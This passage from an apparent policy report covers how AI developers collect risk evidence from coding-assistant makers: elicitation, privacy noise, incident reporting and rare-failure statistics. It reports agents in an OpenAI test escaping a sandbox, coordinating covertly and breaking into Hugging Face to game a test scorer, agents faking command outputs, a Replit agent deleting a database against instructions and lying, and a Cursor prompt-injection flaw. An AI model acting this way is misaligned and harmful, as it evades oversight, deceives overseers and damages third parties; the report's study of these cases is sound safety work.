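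The developer doesn't need to disclose everything at once. It asks the makers about surprises before describing the scenario, because if they read about the stolen password first, they may look only for similar cases. It then describes the scenario, because they can't search their logs for unauthorised logins without knowing that logins are the concern. The developer can withhold the details of dangerous abilities. A maker needs to know that the model can exploit a certain class of flaw, but not how. Barrett and colleagues similarly accept that a company may leave security vulnerabilities out of its public documents, especially if auditors or information-sharing organisations can see the details.

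The makers disclose their configurations, default permissions, total counts and a small selection of logs. To protect their customers, they also run tests on an isolated network, using invented projects with dummy passwords. Each maker runs 40 tasks five times, for 600 runs in total.

These tests can show how the model behaves in each scaffold, but they are too small to measure rare events. If none of the 600 runs included an unauthorised login, the true rate in such tests could still be as high as about 1 in 200, at the 95% confidence level. Even a far lower rate would matter across millions of sessions a month. The makers' records of ordinary use cover many more sessions, but they come from the previous model. The developer needs both the tests and the records, and has to judge how far the records apply to the new model.

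### Separate answers before a group discussion

The developer can use structured expert elicitation to estimate numbers that no log records, such as how often a user who approves commands would notice and stop an unauthorised login. This procedure collects judgements from several people while limiting their influence on one another.

The best-known version is the Delphi method. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), its core principles are repeated rounds of estimates, anonymised feedback and controlled interaction between the experts. A variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds more direct discussion. Each expert studies the question and writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator then shows everyone the anonymous estimates, and the group discusses why they differ. Finally, each expert privately revises or keeps their estimate, and the experts don't have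 to agree.

Experts answer privately in the first round because people tend to move towards the view of the first or most senior person to speak. A group that starts with a discussion may therefore appear more certain than its members were beforehand. In the usual IDEA format, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the percentage chance that the true value lies within that range. An answer of "between 10% and 60%, probably 20%" gives the assessor much more information than "20%".

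Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain how to combine such answers. They fit a probability distribution to each expert's estimates, then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws values from the distributions and calculates the risk each time. The resulting mixture preserves disagreement between the experts. If two experts think that users catch about 10% of unauthorised logins and a third thinks 70%, a simple average would give 30%, which none of them believes.

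The same research group (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) tried the procedure on AI risk in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of how attackers might use AI and asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the numbers in one of them. The experts judged how an AI system's score on two hacking benchmarks would affect the number of attackers, how often each attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much damage it does. They gave two rounds of estimates, with a facilitated discussion of the main disagreements in between.

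The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, which can't go below zero or above one. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder, and differed widely in how confident they were that they could judge their own uncertainty. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but argue that publishing them lets experts see where they disagree. The study shows that a panel can produce usable inputs for a risk model, but it can't show that those inputs were accurate, because there is little data on actual harm to compare them with.

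The study also tried having language models play the experts, which a developer might be tempted to do instead of convening a panel. The simulated probabilities were close to those of the human panel, but the predicted increases in the quantities were often much smaller, and the estimates were less uncertain. A model playing an engineer from Maker C also has no access to Maker C's records, which are the main reason for consulting the company.

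A consultation also differs from this panel because its participants represent companies with products to sell. Anonymity is weak with only three companies, since everyone can guess that the estimate based on strict review came from the company that sells to banks. The developer should therefore limit the group discussion to the shared judgement and keep the companies' commercial figures out of it, which competition law may require anyway.

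### From answers to a decision

The three makers provide the following counts. To keep the arithmetic simple, sessions that require approval run outside a sandbox.

| | Maker A | Maker B | Maker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per month | 4,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| With approval | 60% | 95% | 20% |
| In a sandbox | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| With neither | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Expected login attempts | 80 | 20 | 10 |

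The last row assumes that an agent attempts an unauthorised login in 2 of every 100,000 sessions, based on the makers' records and the developer's tests. That makes 110 attempts a month. If attempts are equally likely in every session, about 27 occur in a sandbox, which blocks them, and 14 occur in sessions with neither safeguard, where they succeed. The other 69 depend on the user. If *c* is the share of attempts that users catch, the expected number of successful logins is

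14 + 69 × (1 − *c*).

In the private first round, Maker A estimates *c* at 15%, Maker B at 60% and Maker C at 20%. The developer's estimate would be about 73, 42 or 69 logins a month, depending on which maker it believed. The discussion shows that Maker B was thinking of bank employees who review each command as part of their job, although the question was about users of all three products. Maker B lowers its estimate to 40%, which gives 55 logins. The others keep theirs.

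The developer now has a range of 55 to 73 logins and, more usefully, a reason to reconsider its preferred option. Requiring a sandbox only when agents run without approval would prevent 14 logins, a fifth to a quarter of the total. Most of the remaining logins occur because users approve them. Requiring a sandbox in every session would prevent nearly all of them, if the sandbox works.

The least reliable estimate is the rate of 2 in 100,000, because the new model may behave differently from the old one. If the true rate were ten times higher, there would be ten times as many logins, but the middle option would still prevent the same share of them. The developer can therefore be more confident about which safeguard works better than about how large the risk is. On current estimates, the middle option would leave 41 to 59 logins a month. If even 41 would be unacceptable, the developer has enough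 reason to reject that option.

For the cyber risk, the developer could use the four factors from the study of AI misuse. The makers can report how many accounts they have closed for attempted attacks, how soon the same people returned, and at which step the attacks usually failed. These answers would help the developer estimate how often people attack and how likely they are to succeed. The makers know much less about the damage to victims, so the developer would have to ask insurers or companies that investigate break-ins.

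Before finishing the assessment, the developer sends each maker the passages that rely on its answers so that the maker can correct mistakes. Maker C points out that its agents often have to download software packages overnight, which a sandbox with no network access would prevent. The developer could then allow connections to well-known package sites and test whether an agent could misuse them. After deciding, the developer tells the makers the outcome and which answers affected it. If the developer has signed the Code of Practice, it should also tell them in advance what its Model Report will say about their advice.

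### Which channel to use

The developer can send different questions by different routes. Schnurr's June 2026 paper for CERRE describes several ways for suppliers to share information with the provider of a high-risk system. His designs need some adaptation for a consultation, because there the information mostly travels the other way, from the product's maker to the model developer. However, he also recommends letting information flow back to suppliers, for example to warn them of incidents that their component influenced.

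He mainly distinguishes information by how sensitive it is. A company can publish general facts, such as its default permissions, so it doesn't have to answer the same question for several developers, as long as it specifies the version they apply to. It can share more sensitive or specific information bilaterally, under a confidentiality agreement. This would probably include the share of sessions without approval and a description of the scaffold.

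For the most sensitive information, Schnurr suggests using a regulator or a trusted third party. In the example, an independent organisation could collect the counts from all three makers and give the developer only the totals, so Maker A, which trains rival models, would not have to show its figures to a competitor. The developer would lose some detail, such as that most of Maker C's sessions have neither safeguard. It would also have to trust the organisation to check that the makers had counted the same things.

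The two sides also choose who starts the exchange. In a "pull" arrangement, the company that needs the information asks for it. This suits most of a consultation, because the developer knows which decision it has to make. In a "push" arrangement, the company that has the information sends it unprompted, which works better when the recipient has no reason to ask. If Maker A turned off its approval prompts by default a month after the consultation, the developer might not find out unless Maker A had agreed to report such changes.

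The developer has no contract with Maker B, which buys the model from a cloud host. It could sign a separate agreement directly with Maker B, or ask the host to pass on the questions along the chain of contracts. For high-risk systems, Schnurr prefers the chain because it uses existing contracts and doesn't require every company to identify and negotiate with every other. These advantages are smaller in a consultation with three known companies. Each intermediary adds delay and may shorten an answer it doesn't fully understand, so technical questions about a scaffold are probably better asked directly. The chain would be more useful for asking hundreds of smaller customers a few simple questions.

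Schnurr also recommends that agreements specify what happens if a company can't or won't supply the information. The developer could decide in advance to use a cautious assumption. For example, if Maker B withdrew its counts, the developer could assume that all 20 of its expected login attempts would succeed. This would also give Maker B a reason to provide its counts if its record was better.

### Trade secrets, customers' code and personal data

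A coding assistant's scaffold may be its maker's most valuable secret, particularly the instructions it gives the model and the rules it uses to select files. A confidentiality agreement lets the maker sue if the model developer misuses this information, but the maker might have trouble proving the misuse. The developer can reduce the problem by keeping the information from its own coding-assistant team. It can also avoid receiving the scaffold by sending the test tasks to the maker, which runs them on its own servers and returns the results. An independent evaluator could watch the runs to confirm that the maker used its normal product.

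Customers' code is harder to share because it doesn't belong to the maker. A log of a single session may contain a bank's source code, internal addresses and working passwords. The bank's contract may forbid Maker B from sharing any of this, whatever Maker B has agreed with the developer. Automatically removing passwords helps, but the remaining code can still reveal how the bank's systems work. Maker B could ask the bank for permission to share a few important logs, describe the incident briefly, or reproduce it in an invented project. A reproduction would also let the developer run the new model on it.

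Logs may also contain personal data, such as the names and email addresses of the programmers who wrote the code. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to use such data and may use only what its purpose requires. A maker that handles the data only on a customer's behalf generally has to follow that customer's instructions, so it can't decide on its own to reuse the logs for a developer's risk assessment. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk to individuals, but the data usually still counts as personal for a company that can reverse the process. The GDPR doesn't apply to properly anonymous statistics, which is one reason to ask for totals when they are enough.

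### The privacy cost of counting

Even a total can reveal something about a single customer. Suppose Maker B reports 50 unauthorised login attempts in June and 31 in July, and a competitor knows that one bank stopped using the product between the two reports. The competitor could guess that about 19 of the June attempts involved that bank.

Differential privacy is a mathematical way to limit such inferences. Before releasing a count, the company adds a random number, called noise, to it. A setting called epsilon (*ε*) limits how much one customer's presence in the data can change the probability of any published result. With *ε* = 0.5, the probability can change by a factor of at most about 1.65. A smaller epsilon protects customers better but requires more noise.

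The amount of noise also depends on the count's sensitivity, *s*, which is the most that a single customer can add to it. A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is *s*/*ε*, and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is

√2 × *s*/*ε*.

If the developer asks how many customers had at least one unauthorised login attempt, each customer adds at most 1 to the count. With *ε* = 0.5, the noise has a scale of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.8. If the true count is 50, the reported count would probably be between 45 and 55, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

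If the developer instead asks for the total number of attempts, and each customer can add up to 20, the scale of the noise rises to 40 and its standard deviation to about 57. The reported number then has a 29% chance of being wrong by more than 50. If there were 50 real attempts, it would have about a 14% chance of being negative. An assessor who received a report of "3" could not tell whether the agents had made few attempts or the noise had hidden many.

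Counting affected customers therefore gives a clearer result than counting attempts, but only if many customers are affected. If all 50 attempts came from three banks, the true count would be 3, with noise about as large. The developer would also not learn that the attempts were concentrated at a few banks, which might be the most important fact about them.

Common behaviour is easier to measure. In the example, 400,000 of Maker A's sessions each month have neither safeguard. Even if one large customer could account for 10,000 of them, the standard deviation of the noise would be about 28,000, or 7% of the count, so the developer could still estimate the share of unprotected sessions reasonably well. Differential privacy works best for the approval rates and default settings in the table of questions, and worst for the rare failures.

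Each additional question makes the problem worse because privacy losses add up. If Maker A wanted to keep the total epsilon at 0.5 across eight questions, it could use only 0.0625 for each. The standard deviation of a count with a sensitivity of 1 would then rise from 2.8 to about 23. The developer therefore has a statistical reason, as well as a commercial one, to ask few questions.

A trusted third party can reduce the noise. If each of the three makers adds its own noise to a count with a sensitivity of 20, the total noise has a standard deviation of about 98. If they instead send exact counts to an organisation that adds noise once, the standard deviation is about 57, provided that no customer uses more than one of the products. That is still too much noise for a count of 50 events.

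For rare and serious failures, the developer would learn more from a few detailed cases than from a noisy total. The makers could ask the affected customers for permission to describe what happened, or let an independent evaluator read the logs on their premises and report how the failures occurred. If the customers' contracts allow it, a maker could also give the developer the exact number under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the noisy version.

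## How does information reach the assessor after a model is released?

A consultation covers only the questions that the developer thought to ask. After a release, customers, security researchers and victims of attacks discover problems that the consultation didn't cover, and they can report these in four main ways. An incident report describes harm that happened or almost happened. A vulnerability report describes a weakness that an attacker could exploit, and usually goes privately to the company that can fix it. An abuse referral warns a company that a particular customer is misusing its service. A complaint alleges that a company has broken a law or a contract.

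These reports may go to the developer's security team, abuse team or lawyers. Those teams may not be the ones that assess the model's risks, so a report can reach the developer without reaching the assessor.

### One failed login

Suppose the developer in the invented example released its model on the condition that products use a sandbox in every session. Six weeks later, a programmer at one of Maker C's customers reads in the overnight log that an agent found a password in the project's files and tried to log in to a supplier's system. The sandbox blocked the connection, so nobody was harmed.

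The programmer may not report it, because the safeguard worked. If she does, Maker C's support staff may record it as a failed connection and close the ticket. If an engineer sees the ticket, he can change the scaffold so that the model no longer reads files containing passwords. That solves Maker C's problem but also removes its most obvious reason to tell anyone else. Maker A and Maker B would then keep using the same model without the fix.

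If Maker C does write to the developer, its report doesn't clearly fit any of the four routes, because there was no attacker, abusive customer, broken rule or harm. The developer may already have deleted its record of the session if the contract limits retention to 30 days.

The report becomes much more useful if Maker C first searches its logs for similar cases. The developer had expected about 10 attempted logins a month from Maker C's 500,000 sessions. Suppose Maker C finds 40, which is too many to be explained by chance. The developer then asks Makers A and B to run the same search. If they find roughly the 80 and 20 attempts the developer expected, the cause is probably something in Maker C's scaffold or in its customers' work. If their counts are also about four times what the developer expected, the model is the more likely cause.

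In that case the three makers have 440 attempts a month instead of 110. If the sandbox fails to stop 1% of them, the expected number of successful logins rises from about one a month to more than four. The developer may still find this acceptable, but it originally accepted the risk based on a rate that was too low by a factor of four.

### What the Code requires after an incident

Experts strongly supported this kind of reporting in a 2024 survey, before the EU had a code for these models. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to judge 27 measures against four kinds of risk, such as disruption of critical sectors. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that telling relevant parties about incidents, near misses and security threats would be effective, compared with 62% to 87% for third-party audits before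 release.

The survey collected experts' opinions, which they gave on the assumption that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and competent regulators supervised it. Only 7.9% of the experts, about six people, worked in industry, so the survey is weak evidence of whether companies would find the reporting practical.

Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to look for serious incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for application providers, users and others to report incidents, by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available". That qualifier weakens the duty, because the Code mentions creating such channels only as an example of how to monitor a model.

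A signatory that learns its model was involved in a serious incident has to send a first report to the AI Office, and to national authorities where applicable, by a deadline that depends on the harm.

| Harm | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
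| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The days are counted from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, not from the incident. The signatory must report even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model, and what the signatory has done or recommends. The root cause analysis can come later. The signatory sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The Code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which addresses an obvious reason not to report.

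At most, Maker C's failed login would be a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses have no deadline of their own. A signatory mentions them in a report on a serious incident if they form a pattern that is probably connected with that incident.

A serious incident or near miss, even one involving a rival's similar model, can be grounds for a developer to update its Model Report or review its safety framework. A developer may therefore have to reconsider its own assessment after a competitor's accident, but it has to hear about the accident first. Under the Code, incident reports go to authorities, not to competitors.

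### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two companies held separate parts of the evidence, and for several days neither could explain what had happened.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and relied on a sandbox to contain them. Most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with more safeguards. The case is only partly about a released model, but the problems in passing on information would have been much the same if all the agents had run on released models.

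The table draws on OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What the company learned | Whom it told |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Apparently not the leaders of incident response |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders traced an alert to agents in an ExploitGym run, which used a software store as a message board and a way into the network | On-call staff, who advised that the run need not stop |
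| 5–6 July | OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator access to the software store | JFrog, which makes the store's software |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by an AI attacker, but didn't know which model was behind it | The public and the police |
| 17 July | OpenAI had read Hugging Face's announcement | Hugging Face, as a customer worried about its own data |
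| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigated a new alert and found Hugging Face passwords in files its agents had stored | Hugging Face, and the public on 21 July |

The first failure was inside OpenAI, where responders knew in June that agents were using the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't recognise the board's existence or importance in early July. The company restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

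OpenAI used the vulnerability route, telling JFrog about the flaw in the software store the day after taking the store offline. A vulnerability report helps a vendor repair its product, but the agents soon found a different flaw in the same software. The more important fact for a risk assessment was that the agents kept looking for ways out of the sandbox, and JFrog could do nothing about that.

Hugging Face had no obvious place to report the abuse. It wrote on 16 July that it didn't know whether the attacker was using a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model without safeguards. If the model was hosted, its developer might have been able to identify the attacker's account, but Hugging Face didn't know which developer to ask.

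The two companies were in contact on 17 July, when OpenAI still thought it might be a victim. They connected OpenAI's agents to the attack three days later, after OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the passwords it had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack. It also told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's software store and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Making the connection required both OpenAI's records of what its agents had collected and Hugging Face's records of what the attacker had used.

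If this was a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, and OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, its first report was due by 25 July, twelve days after the attack ended. The Code covers incidents throughout a model's life, so an internal test is not automatically exempt, but it is less clear how the Code treats a research model that nobody plans to sell. The AI Act's confidentiality rules protect what signatories send to the AI Office, so the public may never see such a report.

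Hugging Face also reported that when its staff first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, the models' safeguards unexpectedly blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers, and sent feedback to the developers concerned. A developer that measures only how many attacks its filters stop would not learn that they also block requests from investigators working for the victims. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it had admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted cybersecurity users, though Hugging Face hadn't said whose filters had blocked its requests.

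### What the investigations added

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the three investigators' six days at OpenAI's offices, during which they examined about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

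The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, could explain the agents' purpose in more detail than the victim, Hugging Face, because they could read the text in which the agents reasoned about their next steps. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion, based on its own logs, that the intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test. OpenAI's first announcement said that the models wanted the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and were looking for a general way to fool the scorer.

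The right safeguard depends on the explanation. If the agents were only looking for the answers, OpenAI could reduce the risk by keeping answers off the internet. That would do little to stop agents from attacking other companies to learn how a test is graded. Checking for impossible tasks before the test would address one of the causes more directly.

The first data OpenAI supplied was also too narrow. OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can easily miss agents that used the message board but attacked nobody. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, including some from the first set. Wijk and colleagues write that they revised their report significantly each time they returned. An assessor who receives logs from an outside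 company should therefore ask how the company selected them.

About 7% of the transcripts were also unreliable, because agents had made a command appear to return something other than its real output. The cases the investigators noticed were small experiments, but they couldn't rule out others. This makes the victim's own logs more valuable as a separate check on what an agent did.

The terms of the investigation did not cover several questions an assessor would want answered, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, and how training had produced it. The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they indicate otherwise. They acknowledge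 that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

### What changed in OpenAI's assessment

OpenAI had run ExploitGym to measure capability, meaning what a model can do when it tries. The incident showed that OpenAI also needed to measure propensity, meaning what a model tends to do without being told to. OpenAI has since created a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. It also plans to test models for such behaviour throughout their development, including models it uses only internally.

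OpenAI expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It is also writing rules about what behaviour staff must escalate and who decides whether to notify affected companies. These rules address the failure in May and June more directly than the monitoring does, because people had already seen the message board.

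OpenAI's plan of action changes its tests, security and procedures, but doesn't include a new estimate of the risk. In July the company said that it would discuss the incident with its safety committees once it had finished its review, under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can therefore see what OpenAI learned and what it is doing differently, but not how much more dangerous it now considers its models.

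Other developers also have reason to revise their assessments. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. It also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, and to be able to run the models involved. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that did most of the damage.

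### Was it the model or the coding assistant?

A developer that receives a report about a coding assistant has to find out whether its model caused the problem. Two public cases from July 2025 show why this can be difficult.

In the first case, researchers at Aim Labs, a security research group, found a flaw in Cursor. Cursor required approval before an agent edited certain settings files, but not before it created them. One of these files lists outside tools for Cursor to start. An attacker could hide instructions in a chat message and wait for a programmer to ask the agent to read it. The agent would then create the file, and Cursor would run the attacker's command without the programmer's approval.

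Both the model and the scaffold were at fault. The model followed instructions in a text it was only supposed to read, and the scaffold let it create a dangerous file unsupervised. Aim Labs reported the problem to Cursor privately, and Cursor fixed the approval rule in an update later that month. Because the public warning describes the problem as a flaw in Cursor, a model developer could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to fix. But the model might still follow hidden instructions when used in another product with a similar gap.

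The second case involved Replit, whose coding agent builds and runs software for users. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, wrote on social media that the agent had deleted a live database after he told it to make no changes. It had also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised publicly and announced that the product would separate test databases from live ones.

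The fault probably lies partly with the model, which ignored an instruction and made a false statement, and partly with Replit, which gave an agent under development access to live data. The incident became public immediately, so the model's developer would have heard about it if it was monitoring social media, as the Code now requires signatories to do. But a developer needs the full transcript, the scaffold's instructions and the exact model version to reproduce a failure, and social media posts seldom include all of these.

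With that information, a developer can repeat the task with the same model in another scaffold, and with another model in the same scaffold. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI repeated the task with the same models in the Codex scaffold, using its standard instructions. In these preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of the original level.

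The better scaffold mostly kept the behaviour from appearing, but the tendency remained in the model. The behaviour may return if an application provider builds a product with sparser instructions, so a fix in one product should not count as a fix in the model.

### Flaws that affect several companies

Software companies have an established way to handle flaws. A researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the vendor prepares a fix, and both then publish the details under a number in a public catalogue called CVE. OpenAI and JFrog followed this practice in July. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, cites JFrog's release notes, which credit OpenAI with reporting eight numbered flaws.

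The practice works best when one vendor can repair the flaw for everyone, but a single weakness in general-purpose models may affect several developers and all the products built on their models. To address this, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that researchers use a standard form for reporting AI flaws, and that developers accept reports about many kinds of flaw, not just conventional security problems. Developers would also promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to all the companies the flaw might affect.

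In the Cursor case, Aim Labs would have submitted one report, and a coordinator would have sent it to Cursor, the developers of the models Cursor offers, and the makers of other assistants. Cursor could have changed its approval rule while the model developers tested whether their models obeyed similar hidden instructions. Everyone would have kept the details private until an agreed date.

Longpre and his colleagues' proposal goes further than the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which at first allowed only member companies to exchange information. It also covers people whom the Code does not protect. Under the Code, signatories may not retaliate against independent external evaluators who follow certain conditions, and can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. But the Code defines "independent" evaluators as those who do not depend financially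 or operationally on the signatory, which seems to exclude a coding-assistant company that relies on the signatory's model.

Wider distribution has drawbacks. A report of a jailbreak often contains the jailbreak, so each additional recipient increases the chance of a leak. Companies may also disagree about when to publish, because Cursor can change an approval rule in days, while a developer may have to retrain a model and test it again. The coordinator would also need to know which products use which models, and developers often don't know this when customers buy through a cloud host.

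A coordinator might have been most useful to Hugging Face, which didn't know whom to contact. Hugging Face could have given the coordinator the server names and accounts from its logs, and every large developer could then have searched its own systems for them. OpenAI would have recognised the name of its own software store. The time saved depends on when Hugging Face found that name, but OpenAI would not have had to discover the stolen passwords first.

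## How much weight can outside providers' answers bear?

An application provider's records can reveal failures too rare for any affordable test to detect, but they seldom include every failure that occurred. The number of failures a provider records depends both on how the model behaves and on how closely the provider monitors it.

### Why tests miss rare failures

Suppose an agent fails in each session with probability *p*, and a developer runs *n* independent tests. The probability that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

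*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A developer that sees no failures in 1,000 runs can exclude only failure rates above about 0.3%. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 sessions, those runs have about a 1% chance of showing it. At that rate, the failure would occur about 50 times a month in a coding assistant with 5 million monthly sessions. The developer would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

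Such low rates are realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. An automatic grader found forbidden content about self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 responses and forbidden extremist content in 4.6.

Recognising an unfamiliar kind of failure usually takes more than one example. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would detect a new kind once it had appeared ten times. If there were up to ten new kinds, a sample of about 700,000 responses was large enough to detect only those more common than 1 in 35,000. The formula above would have given a threshold of 1 in 230,000, because it requires a failure to appear only once.

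If a developer deliberately chooses test tasks to provoke failures, 1,000 clean runs may be more reassuring than the formula implies, and the tests can reveal in a day what ordinary users might take months to trigger. But such tests are a poor guide to how often failures occur in ordinary use. OpenAI's researchers looked at kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Tests built from prompts that had previously caused failures predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases. Replaying a random sample of real conversations with the new model predicted it in 12.

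Models can also often recognise a test. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests but only about 5% of those from real conversations. This makes a test that finds no problems less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that the model behaved better when tested.

Developers can learn more from a small test by repeating each question many times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each question was to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolated from the most dangerous questions to a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that the test questions resemble those people will ask after release, and an application provider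 may know better than the developer what people will ask.

OpenAI's data on real conversations has the same gap. The main study covered about 1.3 million conversations but excluded ChatGPT's business customers, Codex users and everyone who reaches the models through the API, so it contains nothing from other companies' coding assistants.

### From reports to a rate

Suppose the model fails 50 times in 5 million sessions. The provider and its users detect 10 of these failures (20%) and report half of those to the developer. The developer divides the 5 reports by 5 million sessions and concludes that the model fails once in a million sessions, when the true rate is ten times higher.

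To correct for this, let *R* be the number of reports, *N* the number of sessions, *d* the share of failures that somebody detects, and *q* the share of detected failures that somebody reports. Then

failure rate ≈ *R* / (*N* × *d* × *q*).

With the numbers above, this is 5 / (5,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.5), or 1 in 100,000.

Nobody can count the failures that went unnoticed. If the developer knows only that *d* lies between 5% and 50%, and *q* between 20% and 80%, the 5 reports could represent anything from about 12 to 500 failures. Chance adds more uncertainty. Even if the developer knew both shares exactly, 5 reports would be compatible with about 16 to 117 failures.

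The same correction applies when a provider has nothing to report. With *d* at 20% and *q* at 50%, the upper limit becomes 3 / (*N* × *d* × *q*), or 6 in a million, so there could still have been 30 failures. If the developer has no idea of these shares, it learns almost nothing from the lack of reports.

Even people inside an AI company leave some failures unreported. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's automated monitor flagged every case that employees had reported from their own use of coding agents, along with cases they had not reported.

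The detection share also differs between kinds of failure. A programmer will probably notice a deleted database the same day, but may never learn that an agent copied a password into a log. Reports therefore overrepresent failures that are easy to notice, and an assessor needs a separate value of *d* for each kind. The share can also change over time. If a provider installs a better monitor and *d* rises from 20% to 60%, the provider will send 15 reports instead of 5, although the model is no worse. Comparing raw counts would therefore penalise more careful providers.

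A provider can estimate *d* by planting failures and seeing how many its staff and users find. If they find 10 out of 50, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 33%. The 5 reports would then represent between 30 and 90 failures, a much narrower range than before, though this ignores the uncertainty in the number of reports. In the experiment that Anthropic commissioned, testers caught 13.6% of planted commands, which suggests that a low value of *d* is plausible.

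Alternatively, the provider can estimate the total number of failures by comparing two separate searches. Suppose users found 20 failures, a monitor found 25, and 10 were found by both. The monitor found half of the users' failures, so if it also found half of all failures, there were about 50. This estimate is too low if users and monitors tend to find the same obvious failures, which seems likely.

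Some reports will also be mistaken, for instance when a programmer deleted the file herself. The formula counts every report as genuine, so the developer needs to see transcripts before using the formula.

### Repeated tasks and clustered failures

Both formulas assume that sessions are independent. The 600 runs in the invented consultation came from three makers that each repeated 40 tasks five times. If repeated runs of a task in the same scaffold always ended the same way, the makers would have only 120 independent results, and the upper limit after a clean result would rise from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 40. The correct limit is somewhere in between. Jones and colleagues found that a question a model usually refuses can still occasionally produce a harmful answer, so repetition adds some information. They also found that much of the risk often comes from a few questions, so new tasks usually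 add more information than repeated runs.

Failures in ordinary use can be just as clustered. Suppose 45 of the 50 failures came from one customer, whose project contains an instruction that confuses the model. The average of 1 in 100,000 would then be far too low for this customer and about ten times too high for everyone else. The average might also double if a similar customer signed up. An assessor should therefore ask how many customers and projects were affected, even if the provider can give only rough numbers to protect customers' privacy.

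### Data on an older model

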